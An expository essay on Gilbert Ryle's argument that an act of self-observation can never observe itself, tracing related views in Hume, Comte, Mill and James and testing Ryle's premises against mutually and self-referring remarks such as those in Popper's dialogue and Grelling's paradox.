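# Ryle's argument that an act of self-observation can never observe itself

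## The view of self-knowledge that Ryle was attacking

In 1949 the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that an act of self-observation can never observe itself. People comment on what they do, laugh at it and judge it, and they can then comment on their own commenting. But each comment is a new act, and only a further act can comment on it. Ryle used this to explain why the self seems to elude anyone who looks for it, and he held that the explanation leaves no mystery. The argument comes at the end of a chapter on self-knowledge, much of which attacks an older account of how people know their own minds.

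Someone can run into this puzzle without knowing any philosophy. Suppose a woman is listening to rain on a window. She turns her attention from the rain to her listening, and perhaps notices that she was only half attending. Now she tries to observe that act of noticing, but she can observe it only after it has happened, and only by a new act that she has not observed. Being quicker does not help. She may well conclude that there is always some part of her that she cannot observe, and she may be tempted to think that this part is who she really is.

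### The official doctrine

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) called the view he was attacking the "official doctrine". He traced it chiefly to Descartes and thought most philosophers, psychologists and religious teachers accepted it with minor reservations. According to this doctrine, every person has a body, which is in space and which other people can inspect, and a mind, which is not in space and which only its owner can access directly. Each person therefore lives through two parallel histories, one public and one private.

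Ryle's deliberately rude name for this view was the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine. He thought it rested on a category mistake, which he illustrated with a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The visitor expects another building, but the University is the way the places already on the tour are organised. Ryle thought that talk about someone's mind is likewise about how the incidents of that person's one life are organised, and that it is a mistake to look for a second series of incidents behind them. Many readers have taken this for behaviourism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* rejects the label because Ryle held none of the main tenets that now go by that name. He disputed a theory of how people know that they daydream, feel twinges or do sums in their heads, but he did not deny that they do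 these things or that they know it.

That theory gives people two sources of knowledge, both limited to their own minds. The first is consciousness, in the philosophical sense that people are constantly and involuntarily aware of their mental events simply because those events occur. The second is introspection, a deliberate look inward that people occasionally take when they have a question about themselves. Both are supposedly free from error, at least in the bolder versions of the theory, so a person could be wrong about whether there is a table in the room but not about seeming to see one. Freud had made the theory's defenders admit that some of mental life is hidden from its owner, but they tended to treat such cases as exceptions.

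Ryle compared self-luminous consciousness to tropical sea-water, which is visible by the light it gives off. He explained that, on this theory, consciously wondering about the answer to a puzzle is a single act that reveals itself, not one act of attention to the puzzle and another to the wondering, or even two acts welded together. He guessed that the idea grew out of the Protestant need for a private light of conscience, by which believers could know the state of their souls without a confessor, and that philosophers after Galileo and Descartes gave the mind a light of its own because they were impressed by a science so concerned with optics.

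In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Daniel Dennett concedes how obvious it seems that we know our minds "from the inside", and he calls Ryle's departure from the tradition a radical step.

### Onion-skins

Ryle's most sweeping objection to self-luminous consciousness was that there are no events of the kind it is supposed to reveal, because there is no second world for them to happen in. That would not persuade anyone who accepts the official doctrine, so he added objections that do not depend on denying a second world.

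One of Ryle's objections, which he offered as merely persuasive, is about how people back up what they say. Someone who claims that the furniture has moved will say that she saw it, or that she remembers where it used to be. But when friends ask whether she really believes or fears something, she never answers that she does because she is vividly conscious of believing or fearing it, although on the official doctrine that should be her final and best appeal.

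Another of Ryle's objections concerns the verb "to know". To know is to know that something is the case, for instance that a rumble is thunder or that a coloured patch is a cheese-rind. Light may help someone see the cheese-rind, but recognising it as one takes something other than more light. So even if mental events did glow, their owner might still fail to recognise them. People often do fail. They deceive themselves about their motives, and they sincerely deny being irritated when they plainly are. Dreamers do not know that they are dreaming. Ryle argued that such failures would be logically impossible if consciousness worked as this view claims.

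The objection most relevant to the puzzle is a regress. According to the doctrine, a person who draws a conclusion from some geometrical premises is conscious of inferring. Is she also conscious of being conscious of inferring? If she is, the same question arises about that further consciousness, and so on without end, so every mental state, however slight, would sit inside "an infinite number of onion-skins of consciousness". If she is not, the outermost skin is a part of her mental life of which she is not conscious. Being conscious can then no longer be part of the definition of being mental, and the doctrine's way of distinguishing minds from bodies fails.

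How much the regress proves depends on whether consciousness of a mental state is a further state added to the first. Ryle had himself explained, a few pages earlier, that in the official version it is not. Consciousness there belongs to the mental event itself, like a glow that needs no second glow to make it visible. Those who now hold that an experience can include awareness of itself make much the same reply. The regress is stronger against a more ambitious claim that Ryle also found in the doctrine, that a person who discovers her watch has stopped is at the same moment discovering that she is discovering it. This second discovery would be a separate piece of knowledge, since it is about her finding out and not about the watch, so it is fair to ask whether she knows that she has it, and how.

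### Attending twice at once

Introspection, unlike consciousness, which is supposed to be constant, is supposed to be a separate act of attention. To introspect while adding up a bill, a person would have to attend to the figures and to her adding at the same time. Ryle allowed that attention can perhaps be divided in this way, though he noted that some people would describe this as switching rapidly back and forth. He also observed that many people who are at first confident that they introspect become doubtful once they see that it would require two acts of attention at once.

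Even if attention can be divided, there must be some limit to the number of things a person can attend to at once. If the limit is three, she can add up a bill, watch herself adding, and watch herself watching, but she has no attention left to observe that last act. If the limit were ten, the tenth act would go unobserved. Whatever the limit is, some acts of introspection must go unintrospected at the time they occur, so people must know about those acts in some other way. A person's knowledge of her own mental processes therefore cannot always rest on introspection, and if it does not always do so, Ryle wrote, it is "open to question whether it ever does".

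That final step is more a challenge than a proof, since some knowledge of the mind might come from introspection and some from elsewhere. Unlike the onion-skin regress, the argument also rests on a fact about human attention. It does show that anyone who holds the doctrine needs a second source of knowledge for the introspections that go unobserved. The obvious candidate is self-luminous consciousness, which Ryle had just attacked. He compared someone who makes this move to a guest of Charybdis who thinks Scylla the better host.

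Ryle further objected that if people could simply look into their minds, they should be able to settle disputes about what is there easily. Yet theorists kept arguing about whether there are "volitions", or inner acts of will that precede voluntary movements. By their own account, this should be no harder to settle than whether the larder smells of onions. He also objected, crediting Hume, that some mental states cannbe inspected while they last. A person calm enough to study panic is no longer panicking, and the same is true of fury and helpless laughter.

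### What Ryle put in its place

Panic and amusement suggested to Ryle that retrospection could replace introspection. People know as much about these states as about anything else in their mental lives, although they can examine them only afterwards. He reasoned that if looking back is enough there, it may be enough everywhere. Ordinary speech suggests the same, since people talk of catching themselves doing things, and one catches what has already started to get away. Someone catches herself humming a tune, for example, when the first few notes are out. Retrospection may follow almost at once, but because it follows, it never requires attention to two things at the same time. It also doesn't require a private inner world to look into, since a person can catch herself scratching as well as daydreaming, and can report a sum done on the blotter as readily as one done in her head.

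Ryle saw that retrospection would also lead to a regress if it never stopped. A sleeper woken by a knock at the door would recall the knock, then recall recalling it, then recall that, and would have no attention left for anything that happened next. So Ryle said that people keep a sort of log, meaning that they could usually answer if asked what they had just been doing or hearing, not that they constantly look back. In this sense, knowing what one is doing means being ready to say so. A person can be ready all day without any monitoring, much as a person can know French all day without speaking it.

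Ryle said that such knowledge is fallible. Even prompt recollection suffers from what he called "evaporations" and "dilutions", and reports of the immediate past can be careless or biased. Even a perfect memory would not be enough, because someone may recall yesterday's twinge vividly and still not be able to tell whether it was compassion or guilt. She has to interpret it, as she would interpret a friend's behaviour. Ryle therefore accepted that people find out about themselves in much the same ways as they find out about others. They have more material about themselves, since they overhear their own silent talk, but they are less able to be neutral about it.

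The log is the part of this account most open to question. If a person can say a moment later what she was hearing, then presumably something registered while she was hearing it, and an opponent will say that this was awareness. Ryle has to answer that an event can leave someone able to report it without her having observed it as it happened. That is plausible for many things people do, but it is much less clear that it fully accounts for pain.

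### Earlier versions of the puzzle

Two centuries before Ryle, David Hume described in *A Treatise of Human Nature* how he had looked into himself for the self that philosophers claimed to be aware of at every moment. He always found some particular perception, such as heat or cold, love or hatred, and never caught himself without one. He did not find one lasting self, the same through a whole life, and concluded that people are nothing but bundles of perceptions in rapid succession. He did not doubt that he could observe his perceptions, and he did not ask why he had not found the act of observing among them.

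The French philosopher Auguste Comte argued in the first lesson of his *Cours de philosophie positive* (Académie de Grenoble, 2021) that the mind can directly observe everything except its own operations. A thinker cannot split in two so that one half reasons while the other watches, and Comte thought observation was impossible if the observing organ was also the one being observed. He made a partial exception for the passions, which he believed had their seat in separate organs, but added that any strong passion rules out the state of observation anyway. He also ridiculed the method in practice, because it required psychologists to shut out sensation and stop all intellectual work, which would leave nothing going on in their minds to observe.

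John Stuart Mill thought Comte's argument was a plain fallacy. He replied that the mind can attend to several impressions at once, and that dividing attention weakens it but is not impossible. His better-known answer was that a person can study a mental act through memory the moment after it happens, while the impression is still fresh. This works as a defence of psychology, and it is very nearly Ryle's retrospection. But with this answer Mill also concedes much of Comte's point, because an act remembered a moment later is no longer going on. He did not mean to concede so much, since he held that people know of their reasonings "either at the very time, or by memory the moment after", and that they can observe whatever they are directly aware of.

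In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James quoted Comte and Mill at length and agreed partly with each. He thought Mill was right in practice, but Comte was right that a feeling must already be past before anyone can name it or judge it. As James put it, "No subjective state, whilst present, is its own object". He thought apparent counterexamples failed when examined. A man who says "I feel tired" seems to feel the tiredness and observe it at the same time. But James argued that the man's state at that moment is the state of saying that he feels tired, and that the fatigue that seems to be part of it differs considerably from the fatigue he felt directly a moment before. Although these are two states, James granted in a footnote that they run into each other so smoothly that the report is probably very reliable in practice.

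Later in the same book, James applied this to the self. On his account, each passing thought takes over the thoughts before it and counts them as its own, as a herdsman might inherit cattle from the last owner. A thought cannot take possession of itself; only the next thought can take possession of it. James therefore called the present moment the "darkest in the whole series", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Shadworth Hodgson. He allowed that a thought may feel its own existence while it lasts, though this is hard to confirm by introspection, but he denied that anybody can know anything about the thought until it is over.

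## Ryle's argument that no act can be its own object

Ryle reached a conclusion much like James's from a different starting point. James appealed to what a stream of thought is like for the person who has it. Ryle started with ordinary dealings between people, such as mocking, bribing and giving evidence, and asked what happens when someone deals with herself in the same ways. He makes this argument in the last two sections of chapter VI of *The Concept of Mind*.

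Section 6 begins with puzzles that children have. Ryle imagines a boy like Kim, the hero of Kipling's novel, who asks himself who or what he is. The boy already knows his surname, age, nationality and place in class. He feels that "I" stands for something further, which nobody else has, and the harder he tries to say what it is, the less he succeeds. It is like trying to jump on the shadow of one's own head, which is never far away but moves with every jump. Ryle calls this the systematic elusiveness of "I". He does not attribute it entirely to the official doctrine, since children with no theory of the mind feel it too. Refuting Descartes would therefore not be enough to remove it.

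Philosophers meet the same difficulty when they list the kinds of things a person can know. Leaving the knowing self off the list makes it a mystery about which nothing can be said, but including it seems like counting a fishing-net as one of the fish.

### Acts that concern other acts

Ryle's solution depends on what he called "higher order actions", which are acts whose descriptions have to mention another act. A statement that John Doe is mocking Richard Roe has to mention something that Roe did, or that Doe thinks he did, but anyone can describe what Roe did without mentioning the mockery. Ryle warned that "higher" refers only to this one-way dependence and doesn't mean "loftier". Blackmailing a deserter is of a higher order than deserting, and advertising is of a higher order than selling. Remembering a kindness is of a higher order than doing it, though it is no nobler.

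By Ryle's definition, a higher-order act must be about another act. In *Ryle and the Immediacy of First-Person Authority*, Ali (2015) offers his own worry about a sick pet as an example of a higher-order act directed at the pet. The worry does not fit Ryle's definition, because neither a pet nor its illness is an act. Worrying about whether one was right to call the vet would fit, because calling the vet is an act.

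A higher-order act can concern an act that never took place. Suppose a child applauds a man for pretending so well to be asleep, when he has really dropped off. The child is still applauding a pretence, even though there was none. The other act also doesn't have to come first. Someone who bribes a voter is concerned with a future vote that may never happen, so the description of the bribe has to mention the vote as something wanted ("that you shall vote for me"), not as something done. Higher-order acts also differ in whether they affect the acts they concern. The way one side attacks changes how the other defends itself, but a historian cannot change how Napoleon conducted the battle of Waterloo.

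Ryle insisted that describing is only one kind of higher-order act and has no priority over the rest. He was arguing against "intellectualists", who like to suppose that people must put an act into words before they can do anything else about it. He used the example of mimicry. A mimic has to know which gestures the other person made, and she uses that knowledge in mimicking them. Someone who happened to make the same movements without that knowledge would not be mimicking. Supposing that the mimic first describes the gestures to herself and then matches the description explains nothing, because describing them would itself be a higher-order act and would need the thought of those gestures just as much as the mimicry does. Ryle therefore meant his conclusion about self-commentary to apply to jokes, orders and apologies as well as to statements.

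### Turning the same acts on oneself

Children have to learn to retaliate, haggle, tease and take teasing, obey and give orders, and follow and offer criticism. They also learn, rather late, to keep things to themselves, which is another higher-order accomplishment because it means holding back something they were inclined to say.

Ryle wrote that at some stage the child discovers he can do all this to himself. He has told stories and listened to them, and now he tells himself one and is enthralled. He begins to catch himself being insincere, as he and others have caught each other. He gives himself orders and sometimes obeys them. By adolescence he can treat his own behaviour in most of the ways adults have treated it for years, and people say that he is growing up. He learns to treat his habits and motives this way, as well as particular things he has done.

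Ryle concluded that self-commentary, meaning any higher-order act that a person directs at one of her own acts, is the same in kind as commentary on other people. It has the same faults, and these aren't limited to her reports about herself. The rules she sets for herself can be as ill-advised as those she sets for her children, and she has no special wisdom when she controls herself. Ryle contrasted this view with the picture of self-consciousness as a torch that lights itself up with a mirror inside it.

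Ryle offered no evidence about child development for this story, and called its details truisms of the playroom and the schoolroom. His argument depends less on the order of learning than he suggests. If children turned out to criticise themselves before they criticise anyone else, self-criticism could still be the same sort of act as criticism of others, and the argument of section 7 would be unaffected. The story mainly makes it harder to believe that a special faculty is at work.

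Ryle also discussed how grammar can lead us to divide one person into several. When a clumsy man says, "I was laughing at myself for being butter-fingered," the sentence seems to need one person to laugh, another to drop things, and a third to report on both. Preachers and some philosophers have described a person as a sort of committee, with a greedy member and a member who forbids. Ryle thought this was useless as an explanation, because being able to catch oneself daydreaming or curb one's own greed is part of being a person, so each added person would have abilities that also need explaining. The clumsy man describes his laughter as he would describe someone else laughing at him, because he is doing to himself what the other person would do to him.

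### The argument in steps

Section 7 states the argument in about half a page. Its steps are these:

1. To concern oneself with oneself in any way, practical or theoretical, is to perform a higher-order act.
2. "A higher order action cannot be the action upon which it is performed." A comment on a step is not the step on which it comments, and nobody can ridicule something by an act that is also the thing ridiculed.
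3. So when a person comments on her own acts, she always leaves out at least one of them, which is the making of that comment.
4. She can go on to comment on the act she left out. To do so she has to perform a new act, and by step 2 she leaves that one out in turn.
5. Self-commentary therefore reaches at best the last act but one, however long she keeps it up. In Ryle's words, it is "logically condemned to eternal penultimacy".
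6. But no act escapes comment for ever. Whatever she leaves out of one comment may be the subject of the very next.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Ryle supports more with examples than with reasoning. A finger can point at anything except itself, although other people can point at it, and a missile cannot be its own target. The word "logically" in step 5 shows how strong he took the claim to be. A mind with unlimited attention would escape his earlier objection to introspection, but neither unlimited attention nor speed would let an act observe itself.

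Ryle allowed that one comment can be about another, as when someone regrets a sarcastic remark. He ruled out only the case in which a comment and its object are the same act.

The move to step 5 also assumes that each comment concerns earlier acts, which Ryle did not spell out. Suppose a speaker announces that she is about to apologise for making an announcement, and then apologises for having made it. The announcement concerns the apology and the apology concerns the announcement, so each act has been the object of another, though neither is its own object. Ryle's example of the bribe shows that higher-order acts can concern later acts. The assumption is safe for reporting, parodying and reviewing, from which Ryle drew his three main illustrations, because there must first be something to report, parody or review.

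Step 6 matters to Ryle as much as step 5. Anyone who stops at step 5 may think that some part of her is forever beyond examination, which is how the child's puzzle feels. At the end of section 6, Ryle had said that no higher-order act is above criticism, because any that occurs can be criticised in turn. She can therefore examine any of her acts, though there is always one she has not yet examined.

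### The singing-master, the reviewers and the diarist

Ryle's main illustration is a singing-master who criticises a pupil by parodying each word the pupil sings, exaggerating its faults. If the pupil sings slowly enough, the master can parody each word before the next one comes. The master then decides to criticise his own singing in the same way, by parodying every word he utters, including the words he utters in parody.

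Suppose the song begins "Alas, my love" and the singer must parody every word he utters. He sings "Alas", then sings it again with exaggeration. The second sound parodies the first, but he has uttered it too, so he must parody it with a third, which exaggerates the exaggeration and has not itself been parodied. After a hundred sounds he has parodied all but the last, and he still has not reached "my". Singing faster would not help, because each parody is another sound he has to parody.

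Ryle concluded from this that the master never gets past the first word and that there is always one sound he has yet to parody. There is always one sound left because a word cannot be a parody of itself. The master gets stuck for a different reason, which is that he has resolved to parody every sound he makes before going on. If he parodied only the words of the song, he could sing it to the end, but he would leave as many parodies unparodied as there are words in the song. So he cannot both get through the song and keep the remainder down to one sound. The woken sleeper who does nothing but recall his own recollections is in the same position as the master who insists on parodying every sound.

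The second illustration is about book reviews. One critic reviews a book, a second reviews that review, and a third reviews the second review. The second review does not review itself, so any criticism of it has to come from a later review. Ryle said that a patient enough editor could publish a review of any order, but at no stage would all the reviews have been reviewed, even though each could be reviewed later.

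This example also need not involve self-observation. Each review can have a different author, and all the reviews are in print for anyone to read, but the newest one still has no review. This gap cannot come from the privacy of minds or a weakness in introspection, since it appears wherever comments follow comments. That is good evidence for Ryle's claim that self-commentary is the same in kind as other commentary, at least with respect to the gap.

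Ryle's third case, the diarist, again involves one person dealing with his own acts. A diarist cannot record everything he does in his diary, because after he makes the last entry, he has still to record making it. But he is much better off than the singing-master, because one entry can cover many acts. On Tuesday night he can write a page that covers breakfast, a quarrel and the writing of Monday's entry. He can therefore keep his diary almost up to date, missing only the writing of the latest page, and still have time for other activities to record. He might try to fill even this gap by ending each entry with the words "and then I wrote this". Such sentences, which seem to be about themselves, are the most obvious challenge to step 2.

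### A constant lag and a growing one

The diarist keeps up because he can record a day in a few minutes. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *The Life and Opinions of Tristram Shandy, Gentleman* falls behind. In the fourth volume, Tristram remarks that he has been writing his life for a year and has got no further than his first day, so he has 364 more days to write about than when he began. Because he is living 364 times faster than he writes, the amount he has left to write grows as he goes on.

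If he continues at this rate, each year adds 365 days to his life and one day to the book. Ignoring leap years and the days he was already behind when he started writing, his position is as follows.

| Years of writing | Days lived | Days recorded | Days outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 | 1 | 364 |
| 10 | 3,650 | 10 | 3,640 |
| 70 | 25,550 | 70 | 25,480 |
| *n* | 365*n* | *n* | 364*n* |

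The singing-master is always one sound behind, however many he has made, whereas Tristram falls further behind every year. Tristram seems to have noticed the difference, since he adds that even if he were driven to write as fast as he could, he would still be one day ahead of his pen, which would be a constant lag like the one Ryle describes.

If Tristram dies, most of his life will go unrecorded. But Russell proved in *The Principles of Mathematics* that if Tristram lived for ever and never tired of writing, no part of his life would remain unwritten. Tristram writes up the first day in the first year, the second day in the second year, and in general the *n*th day in the *n*th year. Every day is the *n*th for some number *n*, and since there is no last year, the *n*th year will come and he will write up that day. In his hundredth year he writes up his hundredth day, with tens of thousands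 of other days still unwritten.

In an endless life, each day has its own year of writing and each year has its own day to write about, so the days and the years match one to one, although every year contains 365 days. Recording every day seems impossible because, whenever we stop to count, the recorded days are a tiny part of the days lived, but an endless life has no final count. Russell pointed out that the only objection to this is the axiom that a whole must have more members than any of its parts. The axiom is true of finite collections, and he could find no other evidence for it. He thought it appealed to people because they deal with finite collections in daily life.

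Ryle said that nothing left out of one comment is safe from comment for ever, and that the singing-master is never more than one jump behind. These remarks sound alike, but the first can be true when the second is false. The immortal Tristram gets to every day in the end, yet he falls further and further behind. So even if any act can be the subject of a later comment, more than one act may still be waiting for one. The master stays only one act behind because he does nothing except parody himself, and the diarist limits his lag by summarising. A person who tried to describe everything she did in full while going on with her life would be much more like Tristram, but she would die before describing everything.

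The philosopher I. T. Ramsey made a related comparison in 1955, which Ali reports in a footnote. Ramsey held that the self is elusive only in the way that an infinite series is elusive to someone counting through it term by term, meaning that we have never completed our self-description. Ali objects that this reduces the elusiveness to a delay in time, whereas Ryle was concerned with knowledge. The objection has some force, because Ryle insisted that it doesn't matter how fast the master chases his notes, so slowness cannot be the source of the trouble. The delay follows from step 2, because if the comment has to be a different act from the one it concerns, it will usually also be a later one. Ramsey's comparison does fit step 6, though, because someone counting through an endless series would eventually reach any given term, and there is no further term beyond them all that the counter could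 never reach.

### Yesterday's self, today's self and the word "I"

The argument so far concerns acts, but Kim's question was about himself. Ryle connected the two partly by explaining how the word "I" works. He held that "I" is not a name but an index word, like "now", "here" and "this page". Philosophers today usually call such words indexicals. People tend to treat "I" as a name like "Fido" or "Thames" and ask what it names. Since it is not the name in anyone's passport, they suppose that it must name somebody else, an extra individual hidden inside the person.

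An index word indicates something by way of the occasion on which someone says or writes it. When a man says that the train is now crossing the bridge, "now" indicates the moment at which he says it. "This page" indicates the page on which the word "this" appears. Some index words work indirectly, as "yesterday" does in indicating the day before the one on which someone says it. Similarly, "I" indicates whoever utters it. When Gilbert Ryle said "I", the word indicated him but was not a second name for him, just as "today" is not a name that passes from one date to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that "I" no more names an elusive Self than "now" names an elusive Present.

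This rules out the hidden individual, but by itself it does not explain why anything should seem elusive. "Here" is an index word too, and few people find what it refers to elusive. "I" also always succeeds in indicating the speaker. A woman who says "I am five feet tall" has indicated the whole of herself, but she has said nothing about her act of saying it. To explain the elusiveness, Ryle had to return to the argument about higher-order acts. When somebody reports on herself, scolds herself or feels sorry for herself in a sentence beginning with "I", uttering the sentence is also one of her acts, and it is the one she isn't dealing with. Ryle said of the philosopher trying to catch his own self that "his quarry was the hunter", because the act he misses is his own trying.

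Ryle used this argument to explain a contrast that many people feel. It seems that I could in principle completely describe my self of yesterday or of last year, and even your self of this minute, but my self of today keeps eluding me. On Ryle's account, I can now describe everything I did yesterday, including whatever I said about myself then and whatever I left out. I can also describe your acts of this minute, because my describing them is not one of them. But when I describe my present self, the describing is one of my present acts, and it is the one my description misses. I can include it in a description tomorrow, and you can do so today if you are listening.

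Whether an act is elusive therefore depends on who is describing it. No class of acts is elusive to everybody, and no act stays elusive to the person who did it. Ryle claimed only that yesterday's case lacks the obstacle he had found in today's, and given what he had conceded about memory, it does not follow that anyone could actually write a complete account of yesterday. He thought the obstacle in today's case also explained why people find it so hard to believe that their own next act is already predictable, and he denied that the elusive remainder was "any kind of ultimate mystery".

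Ryle recognized one real peculiarity of "I" that remained. "You" and "she" indicate different people on different occasions, but when I say "I", it always indicates me, much as I can get away from your shadow but not from my own. He saw no mystery in this, though he suspected that the constancy makes "I" seem attached to something unique. He noticed that "now" feels somewhat similar.

Late in life Ryle gave a different reason why mental acts are hard to catch. *Where Is I?* (Khashaba, 2006) describes a lecture that Ryle prepared about two years before he died in 1976 and that the journal *Philosophy* published in 2000. In the lecture, a boy at the zoo photographs a lion, a wolf and an otter, then looks in vain for the mammal that the signpost promised. Ryle suggested that people who try to catch themselves thinking make a similar mistake. Thinking something over is a course of action, like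 dieting or training a puppy. An observer can catch someone eating a piece of toast at a given instant but cannot catch her dieting at that instant, because dieting consists in how she manages a long series of meals and refusals.

Ryle also called dieting "higher order", but in another sense. Dieting consists of the things the dieter does, whereas mocking a remark is an act separate from the remark. The two explanations also differ in whether waiting helps. The singing-master can catch any given sound one sound later, but the boy will not get his picture of a mammal in general however long he stays at the zoo. Khashaba accepts that dieting and thinking are courses of action, but complains that Ryle has staged *Hamlet* without the Prince, because Ryle says nothing about the mind that carries them out.

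## Testing the premises: acts and sentences that refer to themselves

A diarist who ends his entry with "and then I wrote this" seems to have recorded the writing of his own last sentence, which Ryle said no diarist could do. Whether this refutes Ryle depends on the two premises his argument needs. He argued for one and took the other for granted.

Ryle argued for the premise that no act is about itself. Logicians call a relation irreflexive if nothing bears it to itself. "Is taller than" is irreflexive, since nobody is taller than herself, whereas "is the same age as" is not. Ryle claimed that "is about" is an irreflexive relation between acts.

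Ryle took for granted that comments never form a loop. This means that going from an act to one that comments on it, then to one that comments on that, and so on, never leads back to an earlier act. A ban on loops includes irreflexivity, because an act about itself would be a loop with one member. But someone can accept irreflexivity and still allow larger loops, and then Ryle's conclusion does not follow.

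### What follows from each premise

Suppose a woman performs a hundred acts, some of which comment on others, and the comments form no loops. If we start from any of her acts and follow the comments upwards as just described, every move leads to a new act, because returning to an old one would complete a loop. There are only a hundred acts, so after at most ninety-nine moves we must reach one that none of them comments on.

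If every comment concerns only earlier acts, comments cannot form loops, and the latest act must go without comment, because any comment on it would have to come later. Whenever the singing-master makes a sound, for example, that sound has not yet been commented on.

Even if no act can be about itself, it does not follow that some act must go without comment, because two acts can each be about the other. The speaker who announced an apology and then apologised for the announcement performed such a pair. The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1962) gave a neater example in an imaginary dialogue in *Conjectures and Refutations*. Theaetetus warns Socrates that his own next question will be extraordinary, though in perfectly ordinary language. He then asks what he said between Socrates's last two interruptions, which was the warning. The warning and the question are therefore about each other,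 yet Socrates understands both easily and answers correctly.

The proof about the hundred acts also depends on their number being finite. In an endless series where each act receives a comment from the next, there are no loops, yet every act eventually receives a comment. Each act can receive a comment at some time without there being a time when all of them have received one, just as every whole number has a larger one after it although no whole number is larger than all the rest. Ryle made this distinction when he wrote about book reviews.

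Family photographs show the same pattern. In a family with one camera, any member can appear in a picture, but whoever holds the camera is missing from that picture. If two members have cameras and photograph each other, nobody is missing from the pair of pictures, even though neither photographer took a picture of herself.

### Whether Ryle can exclude comments on each other

Ryle did not discuss acts that comment on each other, so we have to infer his reply from what he wrote about other cases. He could not reply that acts about the future do not count, because the bribe in his own example is about a vote that has not yet taken place.

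Ryle might have appealed to his definition of higher-order acts, which requires the dependence between acts to run one way. Each remark in Popper's pair depends on the other, so by that definition neither is of a higher order than the other. That stops loops from counting as higher-order acts, but it undermines Ryle's opening step, that to concern oneself with oneself in any way is to perform a higher-order act. Theaetetus concerned himself with his own remarks twice, and if neither remark was a higher-order act, the opening step is false.

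A better reply starts from Ryle's point that the briber is concerned with the vote only as something he wants. Any suitable vote would satisfy him, and the bribe is the same even if the voter stays at home. Similarly, Theaetetus's warning was about whatever question he would ask next. If he had choked before asking it, he would still have given the warning. He could describe the question in advance but not respond to the way he actually put it.

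Another pair of remarks from Popper shows the difference. Theaetetus says he is looking forward to a clever and appropriate remark from Socrates, and Socrates replies that this expression of confidence is highly flattering. Theaetetus has praised the reply before it exists. If Socrates had given a dull reply, the praise would have been mistaken, and only someone who had heard the reply could have known that.

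So Ryle could restrict his argument to comments that respond to how an act went. Such comments have to come after the act, so they cannot form loops, and the latest act always lacks one. But he could then no longer claim to have covered every way people deal with their own acts. He said that self-admonition, like self-commentary and self-ridicule, is condemned to penultimacy, yet admonition very often looks forward. A woman can tell herself to keep her next remark short and then use that remark to complain about the instruction, so that each refers to the other.

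### Sentences about themselves

Apart from larger loops, single acts and sentences can also appear to refer to themselves. A woman who says "I am now speaking" is talking about what she is doing at that moment, which is saying those words. "This sentence has five words" is true, as counting confirms. In Popper's dialogue, Theaetetus mumbles something that Socrates cannot catch. When Socrates asks him to repeat it, Theaetetus reveals that he had said he was speaking too softly for Socrates to make out the words. The remark was true as an ordinary matter of fact, and it would have been false if Socrates had had better hearing.

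Ryle's own account of index words explains how such remarks can be about themselves. Just as "this page" indicates the page that carries the words, "this sentence" can indicate the sentence in which it appears, and "what I am now saying" can indicate the speaker's present utterance. The speaker can pick out her utterance without inspecting it, as a printer can put "this page" on a page without inspecting the page. Yet in the next section Ryle wrote that a commentary on one's performances "must always be silent about one performance, namely itself". Theaetetus did comment on his own performance when he remarked, correctly, on its volume.

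Ryle's illustrations make irreflexivity seem better supported than it is. The singing-master parodies a word by exaggerating it, and nothing is an exaggerated version of itself, for much the same reason that nobody is taller than herself. A straight finger cannot point at itself because it points along a line that leads away from it. These facts about exaggeration and fingers give no reason to think that "is about" is irreflexive too, and words can be about things in ways that fingers cannot. Ryle added that an act of ridicule cannot be "its own butt". But suppose a comedian begins her act with "This is the worst opening line of my career." She is ridiculing her opening line by delivering it.

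### The "namely" test

Ryle's *Heterologicality*, published in the journal *Analysis* in 1951, gives a further argument against some kinds of self-reference. The title comes from a puzzle named after the logician Kurt Grelling. Some adjectives have the property they stand for. "Short" is a short word, and "English" is an English word. Adjectives that lack the property they stand for, such as "long", are called heterological. The puzzle is whether "heterological" is itself heterological. If it is, it lacks the property it stands for, so it is not heterological. If it is not, it has that property, so it is heterological.

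Gomułka (2009), in *Zagadnienie heterologiczności w pracach Nathaniela Lawrence'a i Gilberta Ryle'a*, explains that Ryle's answer began by dividing people into those who give their names when they meet a stranger, whom he called self-namers, and those who do not. A man who says only "I am a self-namer" has referred to a name without giving it. To give a name, he must give a particular name that could follow the word "namely", as in "namely John Jones". Likewise, anyone who has a disease must have a particular disease, such as asthma.

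Descriptions of words work similarly. "Long" lacks the property it stands for, namely length. But anyone asked which property "heterological" lacks can only say that it is the property of not having whatever the word stands for. That answer refers to a further property without naming it, so a listener has to ask which one, and gets the same answer again. Ryle concluded that "No property is ever mentioned", and Slater reports this with approval in *Namely-Riders*.

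Gomułka explains why the "namely" clause cannot be completed. Ordinary descriptions of words have their own tests. We find out whether a word is long by measuring it, and whether it is English by looking at which language it belongs to. "Heterological" has no test of its own. To find out whether a word is heterological, we use the test that goes with that word, so when the word is "heterological" itself, there is no test to use.

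Slater reaches the same result by working backward from the contradiction, which follows only if we assume that "heterological" stands for a single property. The word amounts to not being long when we apply it to "long", and to not being German when we apply it to "German". Since the assumption leads to a contradiction, Slater concludes that we should give it up.

Ryle extended this to the Liar, the ancient puzzle about someone who says that what he is now saying is false. Normally, if a man says "That statement is false", his listeners can ask which statement he means, and he can tell them, for example, "Today is Tuesday". If he says "The current statement is false", he can only answer that he means the statement that the current statement is false, and they can ask again. Ryle pictured each answer as a bracket that opens inside the last one, and wrote that "The brackets are never closed;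 no verb is ever reached". He concluded that the speaker has not yet said anything that could be true or false.

Many remarks meant to comment on themselves fail this test, such as "This remark is unfair". To know what was unfair, a listener needs to hear a complaint or accusation, and there isn't one. But the test should not rule out "This sentence has five words". In an online discussion of Ryle's passage, a contributor named MindForged objected that it does. If "the current statement" needs endless unpacking, so does "this sentence" in "This sentence is an English sentence", which everyone understands. Another contributor answered on Ryle's behalf that here it is enough to quote the words. The sentence, namely "This sentence is an English sentence", is an English sentence. No further unpacking is needed, because anyone can see that the quoted words are English without first settling whether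 they are true.

I think the defender has the better of this exchange, though the defence gives up a good deal.

Accepting "This sentence has five words" means admitting that a sentence can be about itself, so the "namely" test cannot show that nothing can be about itself. The test shows only that some attempts at self-reference fail.

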